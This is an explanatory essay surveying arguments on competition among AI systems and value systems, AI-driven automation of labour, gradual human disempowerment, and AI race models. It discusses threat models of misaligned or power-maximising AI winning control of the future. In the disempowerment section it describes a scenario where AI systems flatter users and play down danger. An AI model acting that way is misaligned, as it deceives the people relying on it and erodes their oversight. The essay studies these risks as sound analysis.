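People have long danced and told jokes, often under severe competition. Bostrom uses the term *Panglossian view* for the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere desirable, and he gives two reasons to doubt it. First, past progress may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would still live on a planet where it survived. Second, even if progress so far was close to inevitable, the conditions that favoured it may change.

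One such condition is that humans reproduce slowly and don't try very hard to have many descendants. A man who wanted as many as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Selection has not had time to adapt human desires to modern conditions. Selection could act much faster on uploads, because a copy is an adult as soon as it exists. If the number of uploads doubled every week, it would multiply by about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. No economy could keep up, so the average income would drop to roughly the cost of running one more copy, and an upload that spent money on anything besides copying itself would have fewer copies.

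Art and play might survive as ways to advertise one's qualities. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of its tail, so peahens can rely on the tail as a sign of health, and some human extravagance may work in the same way. Bostrom doubts that this would save much. A lot of display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need, and an upload could prove its abilities by paying an auditor to inspect them. The displays that survived might also have little value. For example, rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, on the north-west coast of America, publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth in potlatch ceremonies.

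Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either of his scenarios, though he doesn't claim that either will happen. He thinks that if evolution leads to them by default, only a coordinated global policy could prevent them. Without one, people who kept their pastimes might be robbed, or their descendants might lose interest in those pastimes. Everyone might also want happy minds to exist in the distant future but leave others to provide the resources.

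Bostrom does describe one way the less efficient could survive a war over resources. Each side would probably be an alliance that included both the happy and the efficient, rather than one group fighting the other. If an alliance's members could bind themselves permanently, those who joined the winning side would be safe. He considers this a wasteful and dangerous route to a result that people could reach by agreement.

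He would also call it a disaster if the happy minds survived but their share of the universe kept shrinking, because of everything they could have done with the rest. Not everyone's values support that judgment. A religious community that only wants to keep its valley, for example, loses nothing when strangers settle another galaxy.

### Could everyone copy the winners?

The music lovers could grow at 10% like their rivals by reinvesting everything and waiting until the contest was over to spend money on music.

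This is the idea behind the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which says that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so suffer no lasting disadvantage. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), applies the idea to a contest between humans and misaligned AI. Under this assumption, whatever such an AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much *flexible influence*, which they could later use for whatever they want. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy to win.

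Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both want resources, so they do the same things to get them and differ only in what they finally build. The utilitarian doesn't need to be good at getting resources, because others can do it for them. When a parent hires a guard to protect a child, the guard's strength serves the parent's values. Similarly, people who could no longer compete as workers might still have AI systems that competed for them. If the assumption held, a group that began with 5% of the world's resources could expect to end with about 5% of the future, whatever it cared about.

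But the music lovers can start spending on music only when their rivals are no longer a threat. If that never happens, they have the same reason to wait every year, and they never spend anything on music. Waiting is also useless to anyone whose aims have a deadline. For example, a person who cares mainly about people alive today gains nothing from a fortune that arrives in a million years.

Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for particular arguments, not as an established fact, and he discussed several ways it could fail. One is that people who care little about the distant future will end up with less influence over it. He thought this might give misaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the competition afterwards. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value, if people would have cared more about the long term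 after thinking about it properly. Christiano agreed that he worried about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future, and added that some might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai and Christiano also disagreed about what people would tell their AI systems to do. Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that a user could give a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep the user in control of it, and leave the strategy to the AI. Wei Dai thought this was much broader than the modest tasks Christiano had described elsewhere when explaining why such an AI would be safe. Christiano said those examples were for an AI no more capable than its overseer, and that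 the finished system would be smarter. But if Wei Dai is right, the instructions that make an AI competitive also require its user to trust it much more.

### Rivals that nobody can copy

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith argues that the assumption may well be false in important ways, even if people can make AI pursue exactly the goals they choose. The rival that worries him most is the power maximiser, which wants growth and resources for their own sake. If burning a galaxy would let colonists reach the next one 1% faster, a utilitarian and a paperclip maker could agree not to burn it, because both want to use it. A power maximiser has no use for the galaxy except to get to the next one. Rivals who copy its strategy must burn the galaxy too, and no treaty can prevent this, because the power maximiser prefers things as they are.

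Such an agent could develop gradually from agents with ordinary goals, even if no one set out to build it. People often start out wanting money for some purpose and come to want it for itself. Those who never stop to spend it have a slight advantage over those who do, as in the example of the two lineages. Carlsmith thinks this advantage puts steady pressure on values well before anyone becomes a pure power maximiser.

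A moral constraint can be a handicap even against a rival with ordinary goals. If only one side refuses to lie or steal, that side has fewer strategies. Its honesty may also bring it allies, so the constraint isn't always a net loss, but the loss can be serious in a short contest between strangers.

Other agents have no rule against a strategy but hate what it produces. Suppose the quickest way to develop a weapon used millions of suffering digital workers. Someone whose main aim was to prevent suffering could copy that strategy only by causing suffering. Similarly, the most competitive political system might be a tyranny. Free societies have done well over the past hundred years, but Carlsmith thinks a century is too little evidence about the whole range of possible systems.

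Anyone who values living human beings also has to defend them, and an enemy can threaten to take away the air, food and narrow range of temperatures they need. The paperclip maker has nothing comparable to defend until it has made some paperclips.

Agents that care what their successors will want are also at a disadvantage. An agent that wants its values to last has to test every copy it sends out and every new design it adopts. An agent that doesn't mind what its descendants value can skip this testing and take more risks. This has some historical support, since the most powerful societies today are not the ones that most strictly control what their members believe. The indifferent agent's own values don't win either, because its descendants drift away from them, but its indifference to drift spreads over time.

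Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others, whatever their merits. An agent that never checks whether its plans are wrong can act sooner than one that does. This puts careful people at a disadvantage, because if they spent a century deciding what to do with the stars, someone else might claim the stars first.

Carlsmith admits that he picked a convenient rival for each of these failures. A rival with bad values might also refuse to lie, or have something fragile to protect. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. So his list shows that copying can't work against every conceivable opponent, but it doesn't establish whether people will face the opponents on it or how much they would lose if they did.

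### How much could power maximisers take?

Distance might limit the damage. Stars are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever gets to one first may be able to hold it with a small part of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence in space is easier than attack in most respects, and concluded that ignoring power maximisers would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it depends on the assumptions that everything is lost if attack is easier and nothing is lost if defence is easier. The second assumption is too optimistic, because a strong defence protects only what someone has already claimed.

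Physics may also limit what power maximisers gain by using more energy. Accelerating a craft to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%, and makes it less than 1% faster. Colonists who wanted to fill the galaxies with happy lives could therefore travel almost as fast as the power maximisers and still have plenty of energy left.

A small difference in speed can matter a great deal if both sides leave for the same stars on the same day, because the faster side reaches each star first. But a head start can matter more. At these speeds, slower colonists who left 1,000 years earlier would stay ahead for about 110,000 light years, slightly more than the width of the Milky Way. The outcome therefore depends a lot on who is strong when colonisation begins.

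Defence could also be difficult. The most efficient structures in space might be very large and unable to dodge attacks, and protecting them might take so many resources that their owners would have to build less efficient ones. There may also be weapons that destroy everything without giving the attacker any territory. Some physicists think that empty space could collapse into a more stable state, and the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light. If a small group could trigger it, even a civilisation that held most of the galaxies would not be safe.

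### What would the winners' world be like?

Carlsmith thinks a victory for power maximisers could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen. But he thinks people tend to describe the outcome too bleakly. Winners of a long contest would have to build spaceships and solve problems they had never met, so they would probably be highly intelligent and go on learning. They might also keep changing in response to one another, which would make their world more varied than a universe of identical paperclips.

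Whether the competing agents would be conscious matters a great deal. Carlsmith raises the possibility that consciousness comes with any capable mind that has a model of itself and the world and can reflect on its own states. If it does, competition can't remove consciousness without removing abilities that help an agent win. This conflicts with Bostrom's scenario only if some agent in the society must have all of those abilities at once. If agents could rent self-reflection as they rent other services, there might be very little consciousness even on this theory. Carlsmith regards the question as open.

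Carlsmith is less hopeful about other good things. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but that link seems weaker. Some people think anything well adapted to its purpose is beautiful, as a gazelle is, but he replies that missiles aren't very beautiful. Agents who can help or hurt one another benefit from cooperating, but this gives the strong little reason to be kind to the weak. He suggests that a person might see such a future much as they see wild nature, which some people love and others consider a catastrophe for the animals in it.

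An audience member asked Carlsmith why competition wouldn't reward goodness, the way markets reward firms for making what people want. He replied that markets respond to whoever can pay. If the buyers were unconscious machines that wanted staples and paperclips, they could trade very efficiently and nobody would benefit.

### Could competition produce kindness?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic. In a talk given in December 2025 and published in January 2026, he argued that human values might survive harsh competition because it produced them. People who cooperated did better than people who fought alone, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty. It also favoured anger at cheats, without which cooperation would have broken down. Curiosity and play helped animals explore. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty, which let much larger groups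 work together. Even a selfish agent has reason to cooperate when it benefits, so Millidge thinks a society of competing AI systems might develop similar values.

He also doubts that competition makes everything the same. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that seems to offer them few ways to live, but no single kind has replaced all the others. When one species is very successful, others benefit from specialising in eating or resisting it, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Weaker states similarly form alliances against a strong one.

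This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only ruthless agents can survive competition, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who agrees that evolution produced the things people value and doubts that it will keep favouring them. Competition also produced parasites and smallpox. People's kindness to one another hasn't stopped them from keeping billions of animals in factory farms, and their treatment of those animals may be a closer guide to how minds much more powerful than ours would treat humans.

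Millidge accepts that cooperative values develop only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a group can restrain any one of them. They need to communicate well, have something to gain from trade, and deal with one another repeatedly, with memories and reputations that leave cheaters worse off. They must also have limited computing power. A person can't work out the consequences of every possible theft, so a simple rule against stealing helps, and people come to value the rule for itself.

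The repeated arms race described earlier shows why equal power matters. A side that cheated gained 2 points at once and lost 4 in every later year, so cheating left it worse off on average as long as the chance of another year was above one third. With a weaker partner, who could take away only half a point a year, that chance would have to be above 80%. If the partner can't retaliate at all, cheating leaves the cheater better off however long the relationship lasts.

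Millidge gives reasons to doubt that AI systems will meet these conditions. Some may become much more powerful than the rest. They may have narrow goals that leave little room for trade, as when one wants only paperclips and another only staples. They may be able to merge, which would leave no separate parties who need to get along. And an AI with enough computing power could calculate exactly when to break a promise, so it would not need a general rule against doing so. Such an AI might always cooperate without caring about its partners, because breaking a promise never became worthwhile.

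He also describes ways AI systems could cooperate better than people do. They could share their thoughts directly, remember every betrayal and inspect one another for signs of deceit. If inspection made cheating impossible, they might not need honesty or a sense of justice, and those values could fade even though everyone behaved well. Whether this would be a loss depends on whether someone values honesty itself or only its results.

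### Which value systems would each outcome favour?

If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, competition favours patient value systems whose aims need only resources. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible can wait a million years and then create them. People who want to protect the present generation, or who refuse to use certain means to gain resources, can't copy every rival's strategy and may lose ground.

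If the assumption fails, the outcome depends on what the winners are like. In the earlier invented example, careful cooperation cuts the chance of a future shaped by competition from 45% to 15%. The table changes only each view's score for that future. The number in brackets is the view's gain in expected value from careful cooperation, and a minus sign means that the view does better under unchecked competition.

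| The winners' world | Flourishing view | Suffering-focused view | Religious community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in it is conscious | 0 (+36) | 90 (−4) | 0 (+24) |
| Its workers are conscious and miserable | 0 (+36) | 0 (+23) | 0 (+24) |
| Its AI systems are cooperative, varied and often happy | 70 (+15) | 60 (+5) | 40 (+12) |

Under the flourishing view, cooperation is better than competition in every row. The advantage is smallest in the last row, where competition also fills the universe with lives worth living. This assumes that happy AI systems count as much as happy people. Someone who wanted humans in particular to flourish would give the last row a much lower score.

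For the religious community, the 40 in the last row depends on whether the winners leave small groups alone. Agents that are kind only to those who can repay them might have no reason to do so, and the community would then have as much to fear from a society of happy machines as from one of unconscious machines.

The suffering-focused view does better under competition in the first row because a world without experience contains no pain. With these figures, competition is better for this view whenever it scores the competition-shaped future above about 77, which is higher than the 70 it gives a negotiated one. But the earlier doubt about misaligned AI applies here too, since machinery that looks unfeeling might include minds that suffer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, profit and power might matter more than pity in deciding whether to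 use such minds. If a one-in-six chance of such suffering lowered the expected score from 90 to 75, careful cooperation would again be slightly better for the suffering-focused view.

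## What would market forces do to people once AI can do their work?

Selection among value systems might take thousands of years, but market forces could change ordinary lives within decades by removing the demand for human work.

Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. In daily life the three usually go together. A baker who works to feed her children does the work, chooses its purpose and loves the people it supports. If she owned machines that did the baking, she could stop working and her children would still eat.

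Carlsmith expects that with sufficiently advanced technology, people will be uncompetitive at almost all work. He points out that even if customers always want human priests and poets, as some people argue, they will need money to pay them. But workers can serve someone else's values, like the guard in his earlier example, so people could lose their wages and keep their influence if they owned or controlled the machines. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and open to many objections.

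### Why wages would fall

Suppose an AI system can do a clerk's work for c dollars per hour of her labor it replaces, including the cost of checking for mistakes. An employer then won't pay her more than c dollars an hour for that work, however skilled she is.

If the clerk earns $20 an hour and c is $30, her wage is safe. Once c falls to $20, she can't earn more than c, so any further fall in c lowers her wage too. The table is based on her working 2,000 hours a year.

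| Cost of AI for an hour's work | Most the clerk can earn in a year |
|---|---|
| $20 | $40,000 |
| $2 | $4,000 |
| $0.20 | $400 |

She would change jobs long before the last row. If AI couldn't do care work for less than $15 an hour, she could become a carer and earn up to $15, though other former clerks might do the same and push the wage down. Her income therefore depends on which of the jobs open to her costs the most to automate. Looms and calculators each replaced one kind of task, so workers could move to other work. Wages could fall to $0.20 everywhere only if AI could do everything that cheaply, including physical work.

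An income of $400 might also buy more than it does now. Suppose the clerk used to spend half of her $40,000 on rent and half on goods, and the goods become a hundred times cheaper. She can buy the same goods for $200, but she still owes $20,000 in rent.

Competition for computers might also keep c high, because whoever rents them out will charge what the most profitable user is willing to pay. If drug companies would pay $50 for the computing time needed to replace an hour of the clerk's work, her employer would have to pay $50 too, and would rather keep her.

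### Economic models of full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models this competition for computing power, or *compute*. (He is a member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.) He assumes that a finite amount of compute can reproduce any kind of human work, an ability he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling every input doubles output.

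Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, as food and energy production must. He calls other work, such as the arts and hospitality, supplementary. In his account, computers eventually do enough of the bottleneck work that growth no longer depends on people. People may still do some of it alongside computers, and they may be the only ones doing some of the supplementary work.

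In the long run, a person's hourly wage is at most the compute needed to reproduce an hour of their most demanding work, multiplied by the output that one more unit of compute would produce. Both numbers settle at fixed levels above zero, so wages stay positive but stop growing, while the economy keeps growing with the supply of compute.

If replacing every worker would take H units of compute and the economy has Q units, labour's share of income is at most

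H ÷ (Q + H)

When Q is 99 times H, labour's share of income is at most 1%. If Q then doubles, that maximum falls to about 0.5%, even if nobody's wage has changed. As Q keeps growing relative to H, labour's share approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

More surprisingly, total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. If 1% of all workers moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce what they used to. In an efficient economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already contribute at least that much where they are. In a competitive market, employers pay them what they contribute.

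The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed land and energy, its workers would have to bid for them against AI companies and could end up poorer than before. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources just as they own their labour. That may be true of humanity as a whole, but a clerk who rents her home doesn't receive the returns to land. Some workers can also lose even when total wages rise.

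The speed of automation also matters. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and the limit is software, employers can automate a task as soon as a program can do it. Pay then drops suddenly for people with no other task to move to, while people whose work can't yet be automated may earn more than ever.

Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls, long before AI can do everything. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954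 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share.

In a textbook model, the wage is s × k^(1 − s), where s is labour's share of income and k is capital per worker. With k fixed at 20, the wage is about 2.0 when labour's share is 60%, 2.4 when it is 40%, and 1.5 when it is 10%. As automation lowers labour's share, wages first rise and then fall, unless capital grows fast enough to make up for the loss.

The second stage may be a long way off if physical work is hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difficulty to Restrepo's model. In its numerical example, labour's share stays near one half for a long time after computers take over cognitive work, but reaches zero by year 100. If physical work could never be automated, the share would stay above zero.

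### What else could people live on?

Some customers might pay extra for a human, but Restrepo doubts that many would insist on one. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive for medicine, but a congregation may believe that only a human can be a priest. Compute then can't reproduce the service, so Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply, and the priest's income depends on what the congregation can afford. If machine owners received nearly all income, equal to $1 million per worker, and spent 2% of it on human services, workers would earn $20,000 each on average.

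Income from capital would mainly help people who already own capital. Savings of $50,000 that earn 5% bring in $2,500 a year, far too little to replace a $40,000 wage. In one version of the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation increases total consumption but reduces consumption among low-skilled households with little wealth. Stopping automation to protect them would leave society as a whole poorer. In another version of the model, a tax high enough to prevent automation lowers total consumption by about 15% and the capital stock by about 39%.

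Landowners might do well, since AI companies need sites and energy, but the same demand would raise other people's rents.

Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone an income. If output were $100,000 per person, a 20% tax would fund payments of $20,000 a year to each person. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys such policies for stages ranging from AI as only a tool to AI doing all essential work. Restrepo suggests a society could also treat compute as a public resource and share the returns. Taxing companies run by AI might do less harm than taxing people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, notes that AI systems may have no clear sense of leisure, so a tax might not lead them to work less.

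Competition between countries makes AI income harder to tax. A country that taxed it at 50% might lose its data centres to a neighbour that taxed it at 10%, even if voters in both countries would prefer the higher rate.

Money also wouldn't replace everything a job provides. Korinek (2019) points out in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that jobs give people company, status and a sense of purpose, which they can't buy separately.

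### How could people lose their influence?

Property rights and transfers both require a government to uphold them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments might become less willing to do so once they no longer need their citizens' work.

People influence society deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think that much of people's influence comes from being needed. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Ideologies have also needed living followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear.

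AI could remove the need for people without anyone planning it. A company whose managers check every decision may lose to a rival that lets AI decide. Students may not train for careers they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers more dependent on AI. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might come to resemble a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. An ideology hostile to humans could spread among AI systems even if it killed its human followers.

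Losing influence in one area can cause people to lose it in others. Suppose automation takes away most people's wages, and the government taxes AI companies to support them. This prevents poverty, but the government now depends on the companies, and citizens depend on a government they can no longer pressure by going on strike. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that after AGI it would not need them. The companies can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the government tries to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains more control over what they see and hear.

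In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools than ever for making and sharing their art but little influence over the states they live in. In the worse outcome, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford to live. They think this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

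### Would owners, voters and AI advisers stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, gives the strongest reply. If AI systems own nothing, all the income from their work goes to their human owners, even when human wages are zero. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and people could tax whatever was left. Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection when he interviewed one of the paper's authors, saying that humanity as a whole hasn't lost any income if people own all the AI systems and collect the profits.

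Competition may push owners to let AI run their businesses without supervision, but it gives them no obvious reason to give up ownership. This is a good answer to the claim that *everyone* would lose economic power, but it is much less reassuring for people who own very little. Even according to the notes, economic power would probably become highly concentrated.

People whose work AI takes over would still have votes. According to *How to Count AIs*, humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and a large majority could vote to tax the owners. Retired people already receive pensions and have political influence without working. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with large resource revenues doesn't have to neglect its citizens.

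But retired people have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire one day. Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and taxpayers despite its oil money. If a government ignored an election today, its police and soldiers might refuse to enforce its orders, but machines built to obey the government would not. The vote would therefore protect people better if the law settled whom such machines must obey before they replaced the police.

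According to the notes, truthful AI advisers would also warn people who are about to lose control. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would have to reach an agreement, and they would have strong selfish reasons to do so rather than compete until they had all lost power. A warning alone wouldn't end an arms race like the one described earlier, but in the notes' account the rivals would also deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them coordinate.

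Ordinary citizens would get less from their AI advisers than large companies would from theirs. A large company can already hire better lawyers than its customers can, but its advantage is limited because both sides' lawyers are human. If the company could buy a thousand times as much AI reasoning as a customer, the customer's adviser might lose every case even if it were perfectly loyal. Giving every citizen a public adviser with the same computing power would help only if companies and governments couldn't buy much stronger ones.

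The notes also include an attempt to describe a world in which even the powerful lose control. About twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and customers come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, and a shrinking minority insists on truthful AI. The notes estimate that coherent scenarios in which every human loses power, even though AI does what its makers intend, are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a guess, but the ordering seems reasonable because a small group of owners could protect themselves much more easily than billions of people without property could.

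A slow loss of influence would at least give people time to notice and respond. That time would be more useful if they acted while employers and governments still needed them.

### What does the labour market show so far?

There are some signs of trouble for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

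The ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in Germany had fallen by 14% since 2022 in occupations highly exposed to AI (Infobae, *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada*, 2026). Total employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 1.8% over the same period. Longer education and demographic change may also have contributed to the fall, so the finding doesn't show that AI caused it.

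Other studies find less evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports no spike in US graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even counting those who want a job but aren't classed as unemployed in the official figures. A Statistics Canada study, described in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, found that the hiring rate for young people fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace.

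These results are weak evidence about a fully automated economy. Today's workers can still move to tasks that AI does badly, and wages may rise as long as workers can keep doing so. In an illustrative model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Low unemployment in 2026 is equally consistent with that path and with a future in which people always find work. The gap for young workers might be an early sign of wider losses, or it might close as employers and students adjust.

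### Which value systems would lose?

Value systems whose followers live mainly on wages have the most to lose. Suppose labour now receives 60% of all income and capital 40%, and the members of a religion earn 10% of wages but only 1% of capital income. They receive 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%, or 6.4%, of all income. If labour's share falls to zero and the members still earn 1% of capital income, they will receive 1% of all income.

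They might still be richer. If the economy grows twentyfold in the meantime, their income rises from 6.4 units to 20. That helps if they want medicine, books and time to pray, which needn't become scarcer as other people get rich. But they may be worse off if they want land, or enough influence to stop a government from banning their schools, because others now have 99% of the income and can outspend them.

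People who value self-government lose in both outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if the machines make them rich and treat them well. Someone who cares only about the health and comfort of people alive today might be satisfied with the milder outcome. Someone who holds the flourishing view from the earlier example doesn't need most people to keep their influence, as long as whoever directs the machines wants to create happy lives.

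For the suffering-focused view, the result depends on who gains influence and what they want. Most people today pay for factory farming, so taking power away from them wouldn't necessarily make things worse for animals. A few owners who cared about suffering could do more to prevent it than today's voters have, but owners who didn't care could use AI to build far more factory farms, and nobody else would be able to stop them.

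## Does competition make AI developers less careful?

The AI systems in the last section mostly do what their owners want. Competition could make even that less likely, because a company that spends an extra year on testing may lose its market to a company that doesn't. Tomasik's argument that a race can hurt even its winner depends largely on this effect.

### A race in which safety costs speed

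Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise succeeds.

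A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the rival can win only by going below s − d. Going just below that is worth about s − d to the rival, because that is the chance that its AI would succeed. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the rival prefers to undercut the leader when

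s − d > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is above 1. If it tried to be more careful, the rival would drop some precautions to get ahead and the leader would drop some in reply. They would continue until the leader's safety level had fallen to d/e.

The table gives the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
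|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

The teams are equally skilled and use the same technology in every row, so the risk falls from 80% to zero only because they mind each other's success less.

At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain if the leader could take every precaution and still be sure of winning. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the same change would benefit only the leader, because the rival gets nothing from the leader's success. The rival would have a reason to hold back only if the leader offered it a share of the result. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster.)

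The 80% isn't a forecast, because the model assumes that each increase in safety slows development by the same amount, and some safety work also makes a product better. A company that wants to sell an AI assistant has to make it follow instructions, so it would do some safety work even if it cared only about winning.

### More teams and more information

In the rest of the paper, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

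If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e. But the team also adds x to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

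s = µ/(en)

again with a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the safety level, unless the teams had safety to spare.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
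| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. They can make it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five.

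Teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and two teams that learn they are nearly equal have a reason to drop precautions until one of them gives up.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their version, a team with a score of k₁ beats a team with a score of k₂ with probability

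exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m is how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2 in the score, a team wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

Under these rules, races are less risky when everyone's capability is public than when teams know only their own, unless the race is highly decisive. Teams that find out they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the added danger when teams find out they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the first atomic bomb as an example. The US government favoured speed partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

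So the finding about the number of teams is more robust than the finding about secrecy. Keeping AI companies uninformed about each other on the basis of the 2013 model would be a mistake, especially since research on new kinds of AI seems to involve a lot of luck.

### Is it a race at all?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people are too quick to assume that AI developers are in a race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she describes a two-player game in which a player gives up 1 unit to build. If only one player builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. So far this is an arms race like the earlier one between two states.

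Grace then adds a 50% chance of catastrophe if either player builds. In a catastrophe, both players lose 10 units and neither takes anything. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Now each player's best choice is to do what the other does. If both expect restraint, neither gains by breaking it, so they can keep to it without a treaty that imposes penalties, as long as each has good reason to believe the other will hold back.

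Suppose the chance of catastrophe is q and the payoffs are the invented ones used here. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20q and holding back is worth 0, so building is better when q is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10q and holding back is worth −10, so building is better when q is below 90%. A selfish player should therefore always build when the risk is below 45%, copy the rival when it is between 45% and 90%, and never build when it is above 90%.

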